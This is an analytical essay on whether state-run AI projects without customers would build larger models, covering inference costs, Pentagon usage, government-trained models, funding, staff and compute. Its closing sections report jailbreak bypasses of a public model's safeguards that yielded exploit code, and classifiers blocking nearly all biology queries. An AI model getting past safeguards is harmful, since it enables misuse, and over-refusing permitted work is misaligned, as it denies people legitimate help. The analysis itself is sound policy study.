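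These formulas apply whether or not a model has customers. The inference budget is the compute a model's owner will spend on a problem, and a ministry with a limited number of chips has one just as a company does. If a model a quarter as large can make four attempts with the compute the large model uses for one, and the large model succeeds 20% of the time, the small model needs to succeed only 5.4% of the time on each attempt to match it, so a state developer also has a reason to overtrain.

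The pressure weakens as the inference budget grows. With a large enough budget, k becomes so large that the last term almost disappears, and the best model is again the one that is optimal for training alone. The paper's predictions changed little across the budgets it tested, so this would probably take a very large budget. The pressure is also less certain for frontier models than for the small models in the experiments. A small model may have no chance of solving the hardest problems, and pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is right, even if nobody could tell which one.

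### Three ways a government might use a model

The case for a very large model depends on what the government wants from it. Sardana and colleagues' method gives a way to compare different uses. For a given quality, the cheapest model satisfies

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = (1 + R)\,\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where R is the cost of all its inference divided by the cost of training it. If R is close to zero, the cheapest model is the full-sized one, and it gets smaller as R grows.

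The table applies this to the 2.9-trillion-parameter model. Training it would take about 23,000 Rubin chips for three months, based on Josh You's estimate of 200,000 chips for the same period, adjusted for the Rubin chip's faster arithmetic. The calculation assumes that a rack can handle 100 streams of text at 100 tokens per second each, that the model stays in use for a year, and that cost per token is proportional to model size. The results are rough inferences, and the ranges come from the published and corrected Chinchilla coefficients.

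| Use | Tokens per day | Rubin chips for inference | R for the full-sized model | Cheapest model of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hard problems at a time, with a rack and three days for each | 4 billion | 360 | 0.06 | 1.1 times smaller |
| 5,000 research agents working day and night | 43 billion | 3,600 | 0.6 | 1.5 to 1.6 times smaller |
| Chat for all staff, at the Pentagon's wartime level of use | 20 billion | 5,000 | 0.9 | 1.6 to 1.7 times smaller |
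| Chat and agents for all staff, at Meta's level of use | 2 trillion | At least 167,000 | 29 | 3.5 to 4.1 times smaller |

The wartime figure comes from Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026), which reported that Defense Department users consumed 20 billion tokens a day during this year's 38-day air war against Iran. The chat service uses fewer tokens than the agents but needs more chips, because staff work at the same hours, and the table allows for a peak of three times the average. The Meta row leaves out peaks, but it probably overstates the cost in another way, because much of the text agents process is text they read, and reading is cheaper than writing.

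The case for a very large model is clearest when it works on a few hard problems. Even with 2.6 billion tokens for each problem, a year of this work costs only about 6% as much as the training run, so the government would save almost nothing by shrinking the model.

The best model size is less clear for research agents. A laboratory can run more agents if it uses a smaller model, but errors accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, compared with 90% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. If agents can't detect and repair their mistakes, a laboratory may do better with fewer agents and a larger model.

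A large model is hardest to justify for a chat service open to all staff, especially if they start running their own agents. A small model can also handle many of their requests.

### GenAI.mil

The US Defense Department already runs such a service. GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, gives military personnel, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. It began with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported in August that versions of ChatGPT and Grok had been added. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

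Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly. Before it existed, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, on what a senior official called "homebrew, bespoke models". In May, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that by September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. The next day, Graham (2026) gave a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

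The department now faces the same problem a company would, though none of these people are customers in the usual sense. Harper quotes Stanley as saying in September, "We don't have the capacity." Stanley wanted models of the right size for each job, to "reduce the inference side and the inference cost".

The Army ran into the same limit sooner. It offered staff unlimited tokens in May 2026, had used up the supply by mid-June, and then brought back limits, according to TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (2026). Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*, citing Wired, quotes an internal email that left open whether the Army would renew the supply after 1 October.

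When a department buys access to a model, its bill depends mostly on inference because the supplier has already paid for training. A smaller model therefore looks attractive to the department, however much extra training it needed. A state developer would have to pay for that training as well as for inference.

### Chips on classified networks

Classified work makes chips harder to share. The Pentagon keeps its secret and top-secret networks separate from its unclassified ones, so spare chips in an ordinary data centre can't handle a surge of classified requests. Officials plan to put frontier models on both the secret and top-secret networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes Cyber Command's task force with the National Security Agency, set up after companies developed models that are very good at finding security flaws.

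No public source gives the number of chips on these networks, but officials describe a shortage. Stanley called compute "a bottleneck" in DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* and said the department was looking for more of it at every level of classification. In July, the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced that they would run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres approved for classified work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Such plans may become harder for outsiders to follow. After President Trump had Stanley's office renamed, experts urged the Pentagon to share as much about it as before (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

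Current demand on the top-secret network is modest. Stanley said that users of Maven Smart System, the military's main AI tool for planning operations, process nearly two billion tokens there each day (C4ISRNET, 2026). Under the table's assumptions, three racks could handle that with the full-sized model if requests arrived evenly. In a war, requests arrive unevenly and some are urgent. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut the time for choosing targets "from days into seconds". A slow model would suit that work poorly, even with no customers to serve.

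The Pentagon plans to build more computing capacity of its own. Stanley's statement describes national computing centres of at least 100 megawatts each, where it would train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. If the chips used as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025, a 100-megawatt centre could run about 94,000 H100-equivalents, about a twentieth of OpenAI's total. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would take all of them more than six months, and the centre could not run models for anyone else during that time. Newer chips would shorten the run.

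### How long inference will stay expensive

Ord argues that inference will remain a large cost. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for inference again on every task. If new abilities depend on longer outputs, each task becomes more expensive. He also thinks that more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for more inference. OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning model o1 show that 100 times more inference raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimates from the slope of the training chart that the same improvement would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

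Epoch AI replies that the price of any fixed ability falls fast, by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold at an annual rate. In Epoch AI's example, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years if the price fell tenfold a year. Epoch AI also doubts Ord's figure of 10,000, because it rests on a few points from charts without numbers on one axis, and training methods have improved since.

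*The Price of Progress* (2025) also found a fall by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, using benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Some of its data comes from Epoch AI, so it isn't a fully independent check. Both estimates depend on benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that small models trained on larger ones' outputs do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that models below some size probably can't be capable agents.

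A government that runs its own model might not get the whole reduction in inference prices. *The Price of Progress* attributes the reduction partly to economic forces and partly to better chips and algorithms. Companies can cut prices to win customers from one another. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's effective price per token had fallen 38% since 1 August, as it gained business from Anthropic. A government that uses its own chips doesn't benefit from these price cuts. If it keeps one version of a model for years, as Argonne would like to be able to do, it benefits from better chips and serving software but not from newer models that do the same job with fewer parameters or tokens.

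Falling prices help most with tasks that stay the same, such as summarising reports. A government that always wants the best available answer to its hardest problems will keep buying new abilities when they cost most. Cheaper tokens may not reduce the total bill either, because people find more uses for them. The economist Torsten Slok, quoted in Fortune (2026) in June, observes that companies respond to them by running more agents and automating more work. Stanley reported an eightfold rise in the military's daily AI data consumption during the Iran campaign. Growth on that scale would cancel out about a year of falling prices.

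## What governments have trained so far, and what a state project would gain and lose

A state developer with the same chips as a leading company, but no customers to serve, could probably build a somewhat better model than the company could. But no government has publicly started with anything like a leading company's chips, money or staff. The models that governments have trained or paid for are well below the frontier, and most are open for anyone to use.

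### AuroraGPT and Chandler

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, trained its AuroraGPT models from scratch on its own supercomputer, Aurora. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* described a planned model with a trillion parameters, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* gives a planned range of 8 billion to 400 billion or more. The models Foreman (2025) presented last December in *AuroraGPT* were smaller. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the other had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 7 trillion. By the 6ND formula, each took about 8.4 × 10²² operations to train, a seventh of what training Chinchilla took in 2022.

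Argonne pays for the project from its internal research fund, mainly to learn how to build such models for science. Thakur's slides, *AuroraGPT* (2025), list three sets of safety tests. DecodingTrust and TrustLLM cover problems such as bias and leaks of private data, and WMDP measures knowledge that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. The slides give no AuroraGPT scores on any of them.

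Chandler is closer to the secret government model people might imagine. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the three laboratories responsible for US nuclear weapons, built it together. They had a prototype after about a year of work, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model*.

The three laboratories can't easily share their data, so they used federated learning, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the others only the updated parameters. Software averages the three sets of parameters into one model, which every laboratory uses to start the next round. Even this exchange required a memorandum of understanding between the laboratories' executives.

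The laboratories want a model that can answer questions in their field. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project, said that commercial models "often fall short" on questions relevant to nuclear security. The announcement doesn't give Chandler's size, amount of data or test results. The only safety concern in the announcement is that the model might memorise and repeat the laboratories' data.

### Genesis-Science-1

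The most ambitious of these models, Genesis-Science-1, is unfinished. It is part of the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade with AI. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a "trillion-parameter-class" model and includes a promise to release it openly by the end of 2026. In August, the government technology news site FedScoop reported that the model was still under development. By early December, neither Arcee nor the Department of Energy appeared to have announced a release.

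Arcee is responsible for training the model and is basing it on the next generation of its Trinity models. The department's scientists choose the research tasks, supply data and check the results. For scale, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, from the previous generation, has 398 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. According to DataNorth's *Arcee AI Releases Trinity-Large-Thinking as Open Source* (2026), this cost $20 million, nearly half of all the money Arcee had raised.

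If Genesis-Science-1 has the same share of active parameters and trains on twice as much text, it will need about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The 10²⁷-operation run in the earlier examples is about 150 times as large.

The published safety plans deal mostly with what the model may do inside a laboratory. Its tools will run in isolated environments, the system will record every run, and people will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources. The Department of Energy lists five reviews that outside training material must pass: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. The plans don't mention tests of whether the model could help someone make a weapon or might pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Arcee may still run such tests and describe them in its promised technical report.

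### Switzerland, Abu Dhabi and Beijing

Switzerland's Apertus is one of the best-documented state-funded models. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens of public text in more than a thousand languages, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in the Alps supercomputer. They wanted the model to respect European rules on copyright and personal data, and they published the training methods as well as the parameters so that anyone could inspect it. Their technical report includes tests for bias, toxic language and willingness to answer harmful requests.

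Abu Dhabi got closer to the frontier with Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body, released in September 2023. The institute trained the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. On most tests, it scored between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The institute warned users not to deploy it without assessing its risks, which left them much of the safety work.

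The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and China's science ministry support, announced Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. It was a mixture of experts, and the academy didn't publish a full technical report, so outsiders can't calculate the training compute or tell which safety tests the academy ran. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba now build China's best-known models.

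### How far behind these models were

Four of these models come with enough published numbers for a comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| AuroraGPT-7B (2025) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 8.4 × 10²² |
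| AuroraGPT-2B (2025) | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 3,500 | 8.4 × 10²² |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips sustained 35% of their rated speed, the run took between 1 and 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Apertus came out six months later and used 17 to 78 times less compute than GPT-4.5, and the AuroraGPT models used over a thousand times less. Because the industry's training compute grows fivefold a year, Apertus was about two to three years behind and AuroraGPT about five. Falcon 180B came closest, using between a fifth and a sixth of the compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier.

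The fourth column doesn't fit a simple version of the theory, in which a developer without customers trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Falcon did, but Apertus is heavily overtrained, and AuroraGPT-2B has nearly twice as many tokens per parameter as Meta's Llama 3 8B. The Swiss developers of Apertus meant other people to run it, often on modest hardware, so the cost of inference mattered even though nobody was paying them for answers. Argonne trained AuroraGPT-2B partly to test whether its supercomputer could handle a long run.

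So freedom from customers hasn't yet produced giant secret models, as far as the public record shows, though a secret model wouldn't appear in that record. But Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and leader of the Genesis Mission, told Congress last December that some of the mission's models would be open and others classified (FedScoop, *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*).

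### Money

Customers pay for a good part of a company's research, directly and indirectly. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent about $8.8 billion on inference. That left $4.3 billion, less than a third of the $15 billion it spent on research and development. Investors had to cover most of the rest, but they invest because they expect many more customers.

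A state project depends on its legislature for funding instead. The Genesis Mission's first awards came to $320 million. A second round was worth $293 million, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The two rounds together equal about 4% of OpenAI's 2025 research spending, and most of the award money isn't for training large models. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. The largest project in the second round is a $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster.

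This money isn't secure either. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said Congress had to appropriate more for scientific research and put the Genesis Mission into law for the programme to last. Some of the money may also come at the expense of other science, although Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) reports that Gil disputes accounts of his office diverting research funds to the mission.

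But the US government could afford a project on OpenAI's scale if Congress wanted one. $15 billion is less than 2% of annual US defence spending. A state also doesn't have to earn the money back before a rival releases something better, and could keep using a model for as long as it was useful. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before it released GPT-5. GPT-5 was then its leading model for only four months, during which the company made about $2 billion after inference costs.

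### Staff

A government would find it harder than a company to compete for staff. Mahmood's 2026 brief for the America First Policy Institute, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, lists the 2025 federal pay limits as $195,200 for most employees and $250,600 for a small number of senior positions. OpenAI's average base salary that year was about $310,000. It also awarded its staff $6 billion in shares, or roughly $1.5 million to $2 million each if divided equally.

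Mahmood adds that federal hiring is slow and that people who join from industry usually have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Mahmood is arguing for reforms and so has reason to stress these problems, but the brief also describes ways around them. Agencies can already skip many of the hiring rules for technical AI jobs. A new federal programme, the U.S. Tech Force, offers one- to two-year positions to groups of 1,000 people. It received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, though probably very few were from people who have trained a frontier model.

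National laboratories have more freedom over pay because contractors run most of them, so their employees aren't on the federal pay scale. But the laboratories can't offer shares in a fast-growing company. Classified work also requires a security clearance, which can take months to get and normally requires US citizenship. The citizenship requirement rules out many of the field's researchers.

The know-how of a few experienced people can matter more than a larger model. By Epoch AI's estimate, a laboratory that didn't know the post-training methods behind GPT-5 would have needed ten times as much pre-training compute to match it. Choosing the best model size instead of one a quarter as large would have reduced the laboratory's compute needs by less than half.

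### Data

Governments have some data that companies can't get elsewhere. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* points to decades of archived experimental data, much of it never organised, and to simulations of nuclear reactions, ageing materials and weapons effects. The laboratories can also produce new data by running more simulations. Their records of failure may be just as useful. Arcee wants half-finished runs, compiler errors and conflicting logs for Genesis-Science-1, because a model doing scientific work has to learn to recover from errors.

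Much of this material isn't ready for training. Argonne, for example, has to turn tables of measurements into written descriptions. Thakur reports that simple templates produced huge numbers of nearly identical passages, which a model tends to memorise. So the team has another language model write the descriptions, with instructions to stick to the facts, use every field in the record and consider why somebody collected the data.

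There also isn't enough scientific data to replace general text. A training run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 58 trillion tokens if the model is the best size for that amount of compute. If an average scientific paper has 10,000 tokens, the 100 million papers that Argonne wants to collect would provide one trillion. Foreman's target for all scientific text and structured data is over 20 trillion tokens. A state developer would still need to collect most of its training text from the same public sources as other developers.

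The government can also easily share much of this advantage with companies. Arcee, for example, will train on laboratory data once the department has cleared it for release. Classified data can't be released this way, but a model can use it without training on it. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, and a researcher can give such a model a classified document to read. Training on thousands of these documents would probably give the model a better grasp of the subject, as the Chandler team hopes. That would help with weapons physics or intelligence work, but there is little reason to expect a large improvement in general ability.

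### Feedback from users

Companies learn a lot from their users, who point out mistakes, rephrase requests, or give up. Developers can use this feedback to find weaknesses and write new training tasks. Public bodies have far less of it.

The US national laboratories' largest effort to collect user feedback was on 28 February 2025, when about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories tried reasoning models on problems from their own work. According to Thakur, they contributed over 2,800 problems and assessed more than 15,000 responses. If each of OpenAI's roughly one billion users sent one message a week, it would receive 15,000 messages every nine seconds. A physicist's assessment of a physics answer is much more useful than an average chat message, but the scientists were testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the event was partly meant to help those companies improve them.

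Argonne also runs its own service, where researchers can use about 30 models, most of them from companies. It had generated over 10 billion tokens by September 2025. Users of the Pentagon's AI services used twice as many in a single day during this year's air war against Iran.

A government could get more feedback by giving a state-built model to its own employees. GenAI.mil already has enough users to find most of the ways a model fails at office work. But the government would then have to run the model for all their requests, which would bring back much of the cost the project was supposed to avoid.

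The loss would matter least in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks can grade a model's attempts. It would matter more for tasks such as writing a briefing, where people have to judge the result.

### Computers

Aurora is among the most powerful scientific supercomputers in the world. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025), a study of weather models that Argonne trained on Aurora, lists 10,624 nodes with six Intel chips each, or 63,744 chips in all. Each chip can do up to 458 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a little under half as many as an H100. For training AI, the whole machine is therefore equivalent to about 30,000 H100s.

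| Computing power | Approximate equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|
| Share of Aurora used for AuroraGPT-2B (256 nodes) | 700 |
| Arcee's cluster for Trinity Large | 5,000 |
| All of Aurora | 30,000 |
| OpenAI's cluster for GPT-4.5, in 2024 | 40,000 to 100,000 |
| Solstice, planned for Argonne | 230,000 |
| All of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million |

The Argonne weather model sustained about 10¹⁹ operations per second on nearly all of Aurora. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take more than three years, and no other scientist could use the machine during that time. The AuroraGPT-2B training runs used 256 and 520 nodes, at most 5% of Aurora's total. Arcee, a small start-up, had several times as much computing power to train its Trinity Large model.

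Aurora is also awkward to use for this purpose. Foreman lists new and unfamiliar hardware, poor support in standard AI software, and a file system that slows down when other people's projects are using it. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes training software that a team at Intel had to write for itself. When the team increased the number of chips 32-fold, to about a tenth of the machine, efficiency fell by only around 10%. The team trained its largest model, with 220 billion parameters, on just 100 billion tokens, because it only wanted to show that this was possible. So Aurora can train large models, but it has too little computing power to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

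Newer machines will reduce the gap. In October 2025, the Department of Energy announced that it would build Solstice at Argonne with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle, using 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is nearly eight times Aurora's capacity for AI training, but only about 13% of OpenAI's at the end of last year. Scientists will presumably want to use Solstice for other work as well.

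### How much compute would be enough

These numbers allow a rough estimate of when the freedom from customers would make up for having fewer chips. Suppose a company spends a share s of its compute on research and development, and that overtraining costs it as much as a q-fold cut in training compute. A state developer that has no customers and builds a model of the best size can match the company if

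$$C_{\text{state}} = \frac{s}{q}\, C_{\text{company}}$$

For OpenAI in 2025, s was about one half. If its models were a quarter of the best size for their training compute, q was 1.8 to 1.9, and the state would have needed about 27% of OpenAI's chips, or roughly 460,000 H100s. That is about 15 times Aurora's computing power and twice Solstice's. At $2 an hour each, the chips would cost about $8 billion a year to rent. If OpenAI wasn't overtraining its largest models at all, the state would have needed half of its chips, or 850,000.

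Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the state developer has equally good staff and methods and uses none of its chips to run the finished model. Specialised data could offset some of the disadvantage in a few fields. For general ability, the lack of money, experienced staff and computers currently far outweighs the gain from dropping serving constraints.

### Taking over or hiring a leading company

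A government could avoid most of these problems by taking control of a leading company, as some people have proposed. It would get the staff, the methods and perhaps the computers, and could use all the chips for research.

A government that took over OpenAI would also lose the company's income. Without customers, running OpenAI with the same chips and staff in 2025 would have cost taxpayers about $24 billion, which includes the $15 billion research budget and the $8.8 billion that went to inference. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI rented nearly all of its computing power from cloud companies in 2024, so the government would have had to take over those contracts too. Employees whose shares had lost their value might leave for a competitor, unless the government compensated them or took over the competitors as well.

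A government would spend less by paying the company to train one very large model for official use while the company continued to serve its customers with smaller ones. The company would keep its revenue, its staff and the feedback from its users. Josh You estimates that a run of 10²⁷ operations needs at least 200,000 H100s for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, that many chips would cost about $0.9 billion, roughly one and a half times the total of the two rounds of Genesis awards. Experiments and post-training would cost extra, although the company would already have done much of this work for its own products. The company would probably also charge more than the rental price, because it could otherwise use the chips to serve customers.

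The Genesis-Science-1 project is similar, but its partner had raised only a little over $40 million by the time it trained Trinity Large. With OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as the contractor, a government could plausibly get a model larger and more capable than anything on sale. The government's lead might not last long, because unless the contract forbade it, the company could distil the model into a smaller one and sell that to everyone else.

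## Which safety work comes from having users

A company that opens its model to the public has to plan for users it knows nothing about, including people who want help with a crime, children, and people in a mental health crisis. A government that trains a model for a few hundred vetted analysts has much less reason to plan for such users, and could drop much of the safety work that companies do because of them. But it would still need the safety work that guards against dishonest insiders or faults in the model itself.

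### Seven common practices

A misuse classifier is a separate AI system that reads users' requests and the model's answers and blocks those that look harmful. A bug bounty rewards outsiders for finding flaws. The last column of the table is an inference from what each practice protects against.

| Practice | Main reason companies do it | Would a builder with a few vetted users need it? |
|---|---|---|
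| Refusals | Strangers ask for help with crimes or weapons | Partly. Staff can make improper requests too, but many refusals would block their normal work |
| Misuse classifiers | Strangers disguise harmful requests | Rarely to block requests, but they could alert security staff |
| Account monitoring | Some misuse shows only across many requests | Yes, against insiders and stolen logins |
| Protection of minors | Children use consumer chatbots | No |
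| Work against flattery and delusion | Users can come to harm, and their ratings reward flattery | Yes, because flattery leads to bad decisions |
| Public bug bounties | Strangers will look for weaknesses anyway | It needs testers, but they can be its own or other vetted people |
| System cards | Customers, regulators and researchers want evidence | It needs a record of its tests, but has little reason to publish it |

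Vetting makes malicious users less likely but doesn't rule them out. An employee with a clearance could still use the model to look up an ex-partner or prepare a leak. Monitoring helps because, as Anthropic explains, some misuse is detectable only across many requests. Someone might ask for a map of an office network on Monday, a copy of its login page on Tuesday and a polite email to its staff on Wednesday, and no single request would look alarming. Monitoring would also be easier for an agency than for a company, because the agency knows who is behind each account.

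### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because they are the public and restricted versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026.

Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In offensive hacking tests where the classifiers blocked requests outright, Fable made no progress, but nobody in those tests tried to get around the safeguards.

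A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. An outside partner also tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first test.

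A thousand hours of testing is little compared with public use. A million people who each use a model for an hour a day reach that total every 86 seconds. At the same rate, a laboratory with 100 users would take ten days, and few of them would be trying to break anything. The same amount of testing therefore gives much more assurance when the user group is small.

Anthropic removed only some safeguards for approved users. Organisations that defend computer systems got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Its policy was to keep all traffic from both models for 30 days to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that, in tests, the next version of Mythos refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as the company's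 other recent models did.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse, similar to Opus 4.8's. It did not measure Fable 5 separately, but inferred that its level would be about the same because the two versions share an underlying model.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes one model in two versions, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards in the public one. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

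When Anthropic knew its users, it removed the filters that got in the way of their work but kept its monitoring, its alignment testing and some refusals. A secret agency might keep fewer of these safeguards, because it wouldn't have Anthropic's reputation to protect or other customers to keep. The comparison also can't show how a developer would train a model that the public was never going to use, because Anthropic had already said in April that it hoped to offer models this capable to everyone.

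### The cost of a classifier

Classifiers need a lot of staff time. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It also set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin.

This margin affected biologists most. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. The average of less than 5% of sessions therefore combines biologists, who hardly ever got an answer from Fable in their own field, with many other users who never noticed the classifiers. To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define a dangerous request, asked experts to comment, produced new training data, and retrained and retested the classifier. The August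 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic said that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

False alarms are hard to avoid when few users are malicious. Suppose one session in 100,000 is malicious and a classifier flags 5% of all sessions, including every malicious one. Then only one in 5,000 flagged sessions is malicious. A company with 100 million sessions a day would have five million flags, far too many for people to read, so software has to decide which requests to block. A laboratory with 2,000 sessions a day would have 100 flags. Its security staff could read them all, let the work continue and talk to the user afterwards.

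Classifiers can also make a public model look less capable than it is. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The gap was smaller on a test of scientific work, where Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. A state-built model without classifiers would have the same kind of advantage over an otherwise identical commercial model.

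Customers also resist safeguards. Many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their data, and Anthropic worked with over 100 customers on an alternative to its rule of keeping data for 30 days. Under the new system, automatic monitoring will run on records that the customer stores, and the customer will normally do any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, so Anthropic can't search their past requests for slow, spread-out misuse. A state developer might face the same objection from an agency that doesn't want another agency reading its secret prompts.

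### Nineteen days without access

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

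Anthropic described the bypass as minor. It reported that Opus 4.8 and models from two other developers found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

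According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the government's work with Anthropic as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic describes a much narrower technical change, a filter against one technique. Fable 5.1 later let all users look for software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them. Much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to do in June no longer required one.

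An agency whose users all have clearances would already know their nationality, and would have fewer people looking for jailbreaks. Anthropic now runs a programme through which security researchers can submit jailbreaks they find in Fable, and is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a severity scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can find it. A small, vetted user group lowers the risk from the last two factors, but does not lower the risk from the first two if one of its members is a spy.

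### Claude Gov and what outsiders can check

The Claude Gov models, which refuse less when they handle classified information, are closer to what a state developer might want. Anthropic says they "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". They can operate in top-secret settings, according to a source cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*.

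Fewer refusals can be sensible in a model built for intelligence analysts, because they read pages marked "secret" all day, while a page like that given to a public model might be a leak. But Anthropic's announcement gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell how much less the adapted models refuse, or whether the change spread to other kinds of requests. The published results for ordinary Claude models are only a rough guide, because the adaptation was meant to change the models' behaviour.

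Outsiders can check far more about Fable. Anyone with an account can send it harmful requests, compare its answers with other models' and publish the results. They can also read its system card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the latest card and agreed with several of Anthropic's decisions, but argued that its risk ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's decision that the model hadn't reached one of its autonomy thresholds, citing an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

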